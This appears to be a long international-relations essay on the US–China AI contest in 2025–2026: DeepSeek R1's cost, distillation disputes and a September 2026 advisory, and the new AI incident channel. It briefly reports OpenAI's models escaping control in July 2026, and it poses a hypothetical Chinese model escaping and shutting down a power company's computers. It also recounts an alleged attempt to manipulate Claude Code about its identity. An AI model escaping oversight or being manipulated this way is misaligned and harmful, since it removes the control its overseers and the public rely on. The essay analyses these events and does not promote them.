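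The cost caused more excitement and confusion than the scores. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025), DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million. Newspapers soon attached this figure to R1. DeepSeek didn't give R1's own cost until September 2025, when it put the extra training at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Neither figure includes earlier research and failed experiments. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek spent about a fifth as much, which is impressive but a much smaller gap than many people implied by comparing DeepSeek's figure with billions.

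American shares nevertheless lost over a trillion dollars in value on 27 January, a month after DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure. Investors seem to have started taking the figure seriously because of R1's scores and the DeepSeek app's rise to the top of Apple's store.

### The lessons people drew

The table lists four American conclusions. One comes from *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published nine days after the release.

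| Who | Lesson drawn from R1 | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Biden's AI order had held American companies back | Less regulation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chinese companies can come close to the best models, so denying them chips matters more | Tighter chip controls |
| Brookings | Scarce chips taught Chinese engineers to use them efficiently | Narrower chip controls and more investment at home |
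| President Trump | AI can cost much less than people thought | An American industry "laser-focused" on winning |

Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, so DeepSeek had succeeded under regulation of its own. In July 2026, eighteen months after Biden's order ended, Sacks again argued against regulation, this time citing Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports. State laws might still have been slowing American companies, but Sacks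 would probably have treated almost any Chinese success as evidence against regulation.

Amodei expected AI that outdoes nearly everyone at nearly everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*, he wrote that if China could not get the chips, only America and its allies would have such models, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* objected that China could simply steal the first such models, though it might then lack the chips to run them at scale. A blogger, in *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by playing down DeepSeek as a threat and then demanding that China never catch up.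 That seems unfair, because Amodei said he did not see DeepSeek's people "themselves as adversaries". His worry, which fits Copeland's emphasis on the future, was what the Chinese Communist Party might do with a later and stronger model.

Neither Amodei nor Brookings could learn much about the chip controls from R1, because DeepSeek trained it mainly on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American rules allowed into China until October 2023. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect. Brookings may well be right that scarcity encourages thrift, but a thrifty company can still be short of chips, and DeepSeek itself had called access to them its biggest bottleneck.

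The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans were shocked, and Congress responded by founding NASA and funding scientific education. R1 caused a similar shock. But Sputnik also showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket able to carry a warhead to an American city, and its designs were secret, whereas DeepSeek released R1 openly. Around the same time, Andreessen also praised R1 as "a profound gift to the world". Trump's reaction was mixed too. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but when a reporter asked in February whether it threatened national security, he said no and described it as "a very good development, not a bad development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

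The model was a source of pride in China. Feng Ji, the producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that it might be an achievement on the scale of the nation's destiny. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and another with Xi Jinping in February. For officials who had spent a decade calling for technological self-reliance, R1 was welcome proof that it worked, although the company's use of 512 American chips made the example awkward.

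Sacks and Amodei had both reached their conclusions before R1 existed. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Amodei had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. This supports Wendt's claim that the facts did not determine the lesson. It does not make every lesson equally good, because new facts will also fit a sound theory. By contrast, the investors, who stood to lose money if they were wrong, visibly changed their minds.

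### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave the technique its name in 2015. A large model shown a photograph of a husky might put the probability of "dog" at 90 percent, "wolf" at 9 and "cat" at 1. A smaller model that learns to reproduce all three numbers also learns that huskies look more like wolves than cats, which it would not learn from the label "dog" alone. Companies that sell chatbots usually show customers only text, so an outsider trying to distill one has to ask it many questions and train on the written answers.

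AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning models, to improve six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It published those models too, under a licence that lets others train on R1's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca from 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They released it for research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to build competitors.

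No American law forbids distillation itself, and text generated entirely by a machine generally has no copyright in the United States. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on their terms of use, which forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. A customer who does so breaches a contract, and one who opens accounts under false names to do it may also break the law.

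OpenAI suspected from the start that DeepSeek had distilled its models to make R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They conceded that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but said this was not deliberate. Huan Sun, of Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as any publication could make it, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, could not be certain the denial was true, but said other laboratories had reached high performance with the same recipe, probably without using OpenAI's answers.

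### The advisory of September 2026

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks" early in 2026, and that the White House took up the complaint in an April memo describing "industrial-scale" campaigns. In a July post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert campaigns amounting to theft. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

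The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They listed the models that several companies had targeted and the skills those companies wanted. According to the agencies, teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and requests went through resellers that strip out user information or through a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations". When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. They also said that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

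This is detailed evidence that the companies hid what they were doing. It is weaker evidence for the agencies' larger claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount a company took doesn't show how much its models improved as a result. A comparison with similar models trained without the American answers would be better evidence, and for R1's mathematical reasoning, Tunstall's replications are evidence against the agencies' claim. The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek are mostly in areas such as legal work, writing and answering questions. DeepSeek may have learned mathematics by trial and error, as it maintains, and still have gained much of its ability in these other skills from American models.

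Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, which shook the markets in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

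The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly distinguishes being aware of the campaigns from directing them.

The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson went further, describing distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly in computing power and of having "smeared common practices as aggressive acts", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the same statement,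 the ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies and offered talks.

In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) observes that the Foreign Ministry did not dispute any of the particulars about the six companies. The Commerce Ministry didn't dispute them either. The two ministries' replies are also in tension, since one credits self-reliance and the other defends learning from other people's models. Still, the Commerce Ministry's complaint about labels is more or less a constructivist argument, which governments seem to find persuasive when they are not the ones applying the label.

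### What the description changed

When distillation was treated as a breach of contract, the injured company could close an account or sue. Once officials described it as an attack by Chinese companies on American technological leadership, intelligence agencies had a reason to investigate it and the Treasury had a reason to threaten sanctions. The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company that did this would be deceiving customers on suspicion, and as The Next Web points out, an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Few people would recommend this in response to an ordinary breach of contract.

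It is harder to establish whether the agencies would treat an allied or American company the same way. They appear to have issued no comparable advisory about one. That would prove a double standard only if a British or American company had distilled models on a similar scale and with similar concealment, and no such case has come to light. Alpaca is too small and too open to be comparable. The Commerce Ministry says that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, but this often needs no deception because the leading Chinese laboratories give their models away. The agencies call distillation in general "legitimate and useful". They condemn the combination of scale, secrecy and broken terms, and a government could apply that standard to any company.

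However, the standard still depends indirectly on nationality. OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, and other American companies have their own regional restrictions. A French developer can buy an ordinary subscription, while a Chinese one needs a go-between even to test the model or write code with it. The agencies treat the use of go-betweens as a sign of malice. Some of the concealment is therefore a response to exclusion, and it gives Americans another reason to exclude Chinese users, which is Wendt's cycle on a small scale. The cycle explains only part of the conduct, because a French company that wanted to train a competing model would also have to hide its purpose.

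### The realist reply

A realist can accept all of this and still say that the label hardly matters. The agencies write that distillation lets Chinese companies develop models much faster and at lower cost. If so, it helps China narrow an American lead that is already only months long, and a US government that fears relative loss would object whether people called the practice theft or research. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the extracted abilities may reach the Chinese armed forces through military-civil fusion. On this view, the government calls distillation an "attack" because it has already decided to defend its lead.

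American history offers some support for the idea that a country's view of intellectual property depends a good deal on whether it leads or trails in technology. In the 1790s Britain led the world in textile machinery and banned the export of the machines and the emigration of workers who could build them. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, proposed rewards for people who brought such secrets to America. Americans have become more opposed to copying since they took the lead.

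But the narrowing gap does not explain why officials objected to distillation in particular. DeepSeek also caught up by inventing an efficient training method, and no agency called that malicious. Trump even welcomed the result. A realist might answer that governments object where objecting could work, and that Washington can act against fake accounts but can't stop a rival from having good ideas. This is a strong answer, but shared rules about what counts as stealing still explain an important part of the objection.

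The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the race narrative. A model that learns mainly by imitating others will tend to stay behind them, so if distillation is the core of Chinese AI, American companies could widen their lead by guarding their models better, and China is less likely to win a race than Sacks feared. Chinese companies that can overtake American ones must be doing something besides copying. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet K3 beat American models at some coding tasks, so a model trained on another's outputs can evidently surpass it in some areas. American officials have tended to describe China as both a thief that depends on America and a competitor about to surpass it, without saying how much of each they believe.

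### Applying the tests

If the agencies are right that the distillation campaigns began in 2024, they began before the hostile label appeared. That counts against a self-fulfilling prophecy, although OpenAI had blocked Chinese users before the campaigns started.

American policy changed while the technique stayed the same. Trump saw no security threat in February 2025, when OpenAI's suspicions were already in the news, but seventeen months later his Treasury secretary, Bessent, was threatening sanctions. Chinese models had improved a lot in between, however, and Bessent wrote his post in the week after Kimi K3 came out, which is the timing a realist would expect. Part of the apparent change may also be that different officials were speaking, since Bresnick predicted in January 2025 that national security officials would like DeepSeek less than technologists did.

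The US government accuses Chinese companies of taking what is not theirs, and the Chinese government accuses Washington of withholding what it should share. Rivals who share an idea of property and trade could have this quarrel. Neither government suggested that the other had no right to develop AI, and China was still offering talks weeks before Trump and Xi were due to discuss the subject.

The last test is whether the hostility would survive a change of interests, and Hamilton's example suggests that hostility over distillation might not. If Chinese companies took the lead and stopped releasing their models openly, American companies would have good reason to distil those models, and Beijing to call it an attack.

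## US–China talks on AI, from nuclear weapons to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Seventeen days after the American advisory on distillation, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that their governments would hold talks on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. Enemies in Wendt's sense set no limits on their contest, so agreed limits are evidence that two states are not enemies. The strength of that evidence depends on what each government gave up, because some limits suit enemies too.

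### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on Chinese companies. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and announced no second round before Biden left office.

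Biden and Xi reached a more definite result when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China had therefore changed its position, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024.

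The commitment concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons, but does not limit how many a state may build or when it may fire them. A president with only a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still formally be in control. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, and neither is known to have wanted a machine that launches missiles by itself, so keeping the promise requires them to give up very little. Still, each leader accepted that control of his own arsenal was a proper subject for a joint promise, which great powers do not readily accept.

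### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House said that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear arms control, strategic stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. A government that makes strategic stability the aim of a whole relationship presumably expects the other state to continue to exist.

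Chinese and American specialists differed over what this meant for AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels for consultation as uncertain.

Meanwhile, American officials had continued to treat China as an opponent. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and the White House memo on the theft of AI. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges that a California mayor had acted as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Rivals can behave like this and still talk, and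 it is unsurprising that their disputes extend beyond chips.

### What the two governments announced in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's Commerce Ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in New York the two men handled both AI and tariffs, which made it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

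Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
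| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The accounts differ only in the name and one preposition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also promised to work faster on military crisis communications.

The two governments did not announce any binding limit on what either may build. The White House also did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that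 "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Beijing was more positive about talks, at least in public, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Did the dialogue meet?

At the start of October, a social media account of China's state broadcaster described what Chinese officials wanted from the November session. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("Yuyuan Tantian: what the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss") reproduces the post. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September, so the real work would come in November. The account suggested that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a grave risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly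 and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. It also said more countries should have a voice.

But when a Bloomberg reporter asked for a date on 8 October, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later the public still did not know who would staff the incident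 channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI for part of an hour. Five days later, the Chinese magazine Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri proposing that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The column's photo caption still listed the next session for November.

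No announcement of a formal session had come to light by 5 December. The governments may have held one quietly, or Washington may count the technical conversations, or the leaders' own talk, as the exchange it promised "by November". The Chinese wording, "in November", is harder to satisfy with conversations that Rubio was already describing in the past tense on the 10th. Both governments seem to have been readier to talk about trade. China's Commerce Ministry gave the date and format of the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, which met by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

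### What Shenzhen added

On his return, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

However, Bessent gave more than one version. He also said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the last version because a human launched it, but it breaks the first because no human is involved when a drone decides whom to kill. Armies are automating these smaller decisions, so it matters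 a great deal which version the two presidents had in mind.

In the Chinese account, a Xinhua report edited by Xiong (2026) and titled *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asks for more coordination on AI's security risks and wants AI always to remain under human control. The report does not mention military decisions, so it does not settle the matter. The two leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua printed, but a promise described by only one party is weak evidence of what the other will do.

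### One technology, two names

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and now calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House reported that both sides had agreed to use his term. The State Council used "AI" throughout its own account. Two months later, a single Xinhua report described Trump asking for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talking about AI. Chinese officials seem to use Trump's term only when quoting him. They may simply not want to rewrite their laws and plans to please a foreign leader, since these all use the ordinary Chinese word for AI.

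A shared name could help people recognise what Wendt calls a common fate if it marked a common danger. Zeng Yi uses the Chinese word for superintelligence for such a danger, but Alibaba's chief executive uses it for his company's goal, so a Chinese listener could take it to mean something to pursue as easily as something to fear.

Trump's usage fits neither very well, because he applies the term to all AI. The dialogue's American title suggests that the two governments are discussing machines far more intelligent than people, but the subject may be an ordinary chatbot that leaked someone's files. The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Both governments use the phrase "risks and benefits", which covers AI as both a danger and a prize. Bessent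 also treated it as both when he defended the understanding on military AI and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

The term could also do some harm. If an American official truthfully says that China is investing heavily in "super intelligence", meaning office software, a member of Congress may think China is racing to build the superintelligence Aschenbrenner wrote about. Beijing could misread American speeches in the same way. There is no sign that anyone has changed a policy because of the name yet, and it may fall out of use once the man who chose it is gone.

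### Shared danger, bargain or show

A constructivist would most like to explain the talks by common fate, since AI that escapes its owners threatens both countries. Both governments had reason to take this threat seriously after OpenAI's models escaped in July, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that Beijing does. The Chinese agenda for November mentions models that escape, and also calls for recording incidents so that both sides can learn how the risks develop. Such records would be useful even for accidents that never crossed a border.

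American conduct fits this explanation less well. A government that mainly feared losing control of AI would presumably regulate its own companies first, since it can do that without Beijing's agreement. Trump said he would leave the rules as they were. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global regulation at Shenzhen. China has stricter domestic rules and asks for more international ones, so common fate may explain more of what Beijing says. Yet even if Beijing did not fear losing control of AI, it would have reason to ask for international rules that would slow the leader in AI or give China access to the leader's methods.

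Self-interest between rivals explains more of the evidence, as the incident channel illustrates. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese model escapes human control and starts shutting down computers at an American power company. Washington can see the damage but thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Beijing then sends a message saying it was an accident.

The message is useful to Washington only if Beijing would be less likely to send it in an attack than in an accident. Suppose Beijing would send it in 80 percent of accidents. If it would also send it in 80 percent of attacks, as cover, the chance of an accident remains 50 percent. But if the channel requires the sender to hand over something useful, such as the model's records and a way to stop it, an attacker would rarely send the message, say 5 percent of the time. The chance that it was an accident then rises to 0.40 out of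 0.425, or about 94 percent, and Washington has a good reason to hold its fire.

The channel also makes silence evidence against an accident. With the same numbers, if Beijing sends nothing, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to report its own accidents, at least those the other is likely to notice, even if it neither likes the other government nor shares its fears.

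The example also shows why the channel is hard to build. The records that would convince Washington might reveal how the Chinese model works, and an American laboratory would be just as reluctant to send such records to Beijing. Rivals will want alerts that are as convincing as possible while disclosing little. According to Stan, the American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as threats to national security. A government would propose this if it wanted to avoid a mistaken war and keep everything else to itself. In Wendt's terms this is compliance of the second degree, which fits a Lockean culture.

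All this may also be just talk. Since September the two governments have not announced a definition, staff or a reporting deadline. Three days before Shenzhen, Washington restricted China's access to rented chips, but both leaders still praised the relationship. A government can break an agreement to "exchange views" only by refusing to speak, and a refusal is difficult to prove if nobody announces the meetings.

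Talks may still have some effect. Both governments have now said publicly that each should tell the other about serious AI accidents. If Washington kept one secret and Beijing found out, Chinese officials could cite the American president's own promise. But such promises embarrass governments more than they restrain them, and the evidence so far points to a modest bargain that the two governments have announced but not yet visibly carried out.

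A real accident would provide more evidence. A government that reported a failure its rival would never have discovered would be acting as though the danger were shared, whereas self-interest would be enough to explain reporting only the failures its rival was bound to notice.

### Hotlines between enemies

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison is also the realist's best objection to treating the channel as a sign of rivalry, because the United States and the Soviet Union built their hotline while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other.

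During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have misjudged the purpose of the flights.

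Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that potential enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and can cooperate to avoid it while preparing for it. On this view, a channel for AI incidents is evidence that two states are dangerous to each other, since allies such as Britain and the United States have less need of one.

Wendt could answer that an enemy, by his definition, recognises no limits of its own but may still be held back by weakness or by fear of what the other would do. If Washington and Moscow talked only because a nuclear war would have killed them both, their restraint was of the first degree, and two enemies could have shown it. He could add that by 1963 the two had recognised each other for thirty years and had ambassadors in each other's capitals, so "enemy" may describe their propaganda better than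 their relations. But that second answer is hard to reconcile with his own use of the cold war to show how shared hostility sustains itself. He can't easily count the superpowers as enemies when explaining their threats and then reclassify them as rivals to explain why they installed a teleprinter link.

The first answer is sound, but it implies that the existence of a channel proves little. What the two governments do with it matters more. In 1971, eight years after the hotline agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Washington and Beijing have not yet specified what kind of AI incident they mean. It would be unfair to blame them after only ten weeks, though AI has been developing faster than missiles did.

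The two countries' own record with hotlines is less encouraging. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Chinese officials have tended to grant such conversations when relations are good and withhold them when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want them. Unless the two governments agree about this, the AI channel could also go unused when it is needed.

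### Four tests for friendlier conduct

With small changes, the tests applied so far to hostility also work for cooperation. If friendly words produced friendly conduct, the words should have come first. To some extent they did, since Trump and Xi adopted "strategic stability" in May and agreed on the dialogue in September. Trump's habit of calling Xi his friend even resembles Gorbachev's altercasting. But the truce of November 2025 came before both, and American fear of losing rare earths had helped produce it.

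Policy changed while capabilities were also changing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and Moonshot released Kimi K3. The escape gave Washington a reason to fear accidents, and Kimi K3 showed it a stronger competitor, with whom realists would expect it to bargain. Both events came about two months before the September agreement, so the timing can't show whether the agreement came from common fate or a change in power. The American request is better evidence. The Americans asked for an alert about threats to national security, which points towards bargaining.

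The dialogue is fairly clearly mutual. Both governments wanted it, announced it in almost the same words and kept it alive through the distillation advisory and the November chip rule. They disagree about who else should take part. Beijing wants to include other countries, while Kratsios rejects anything that resembles world government. Friends in Wendt's sense could disagree about that, but they would trust each other more than Rubio trusts China. Asked about the talks, he said the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest.

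It is still unknown whether the cooperation would survive once it became inconvenient. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain the relationship. Xi reminded Trump in Shenzhen that Taiwan could still upset the relationship. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

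In Shenzhen Trump promised Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant this as reassurance, but it also illustrates Copeland's objection to Wendt, because neither man will always be in charge and an American president can serve at most two terms. Written duties and a staffed office might keep the arrangement going under their successors.
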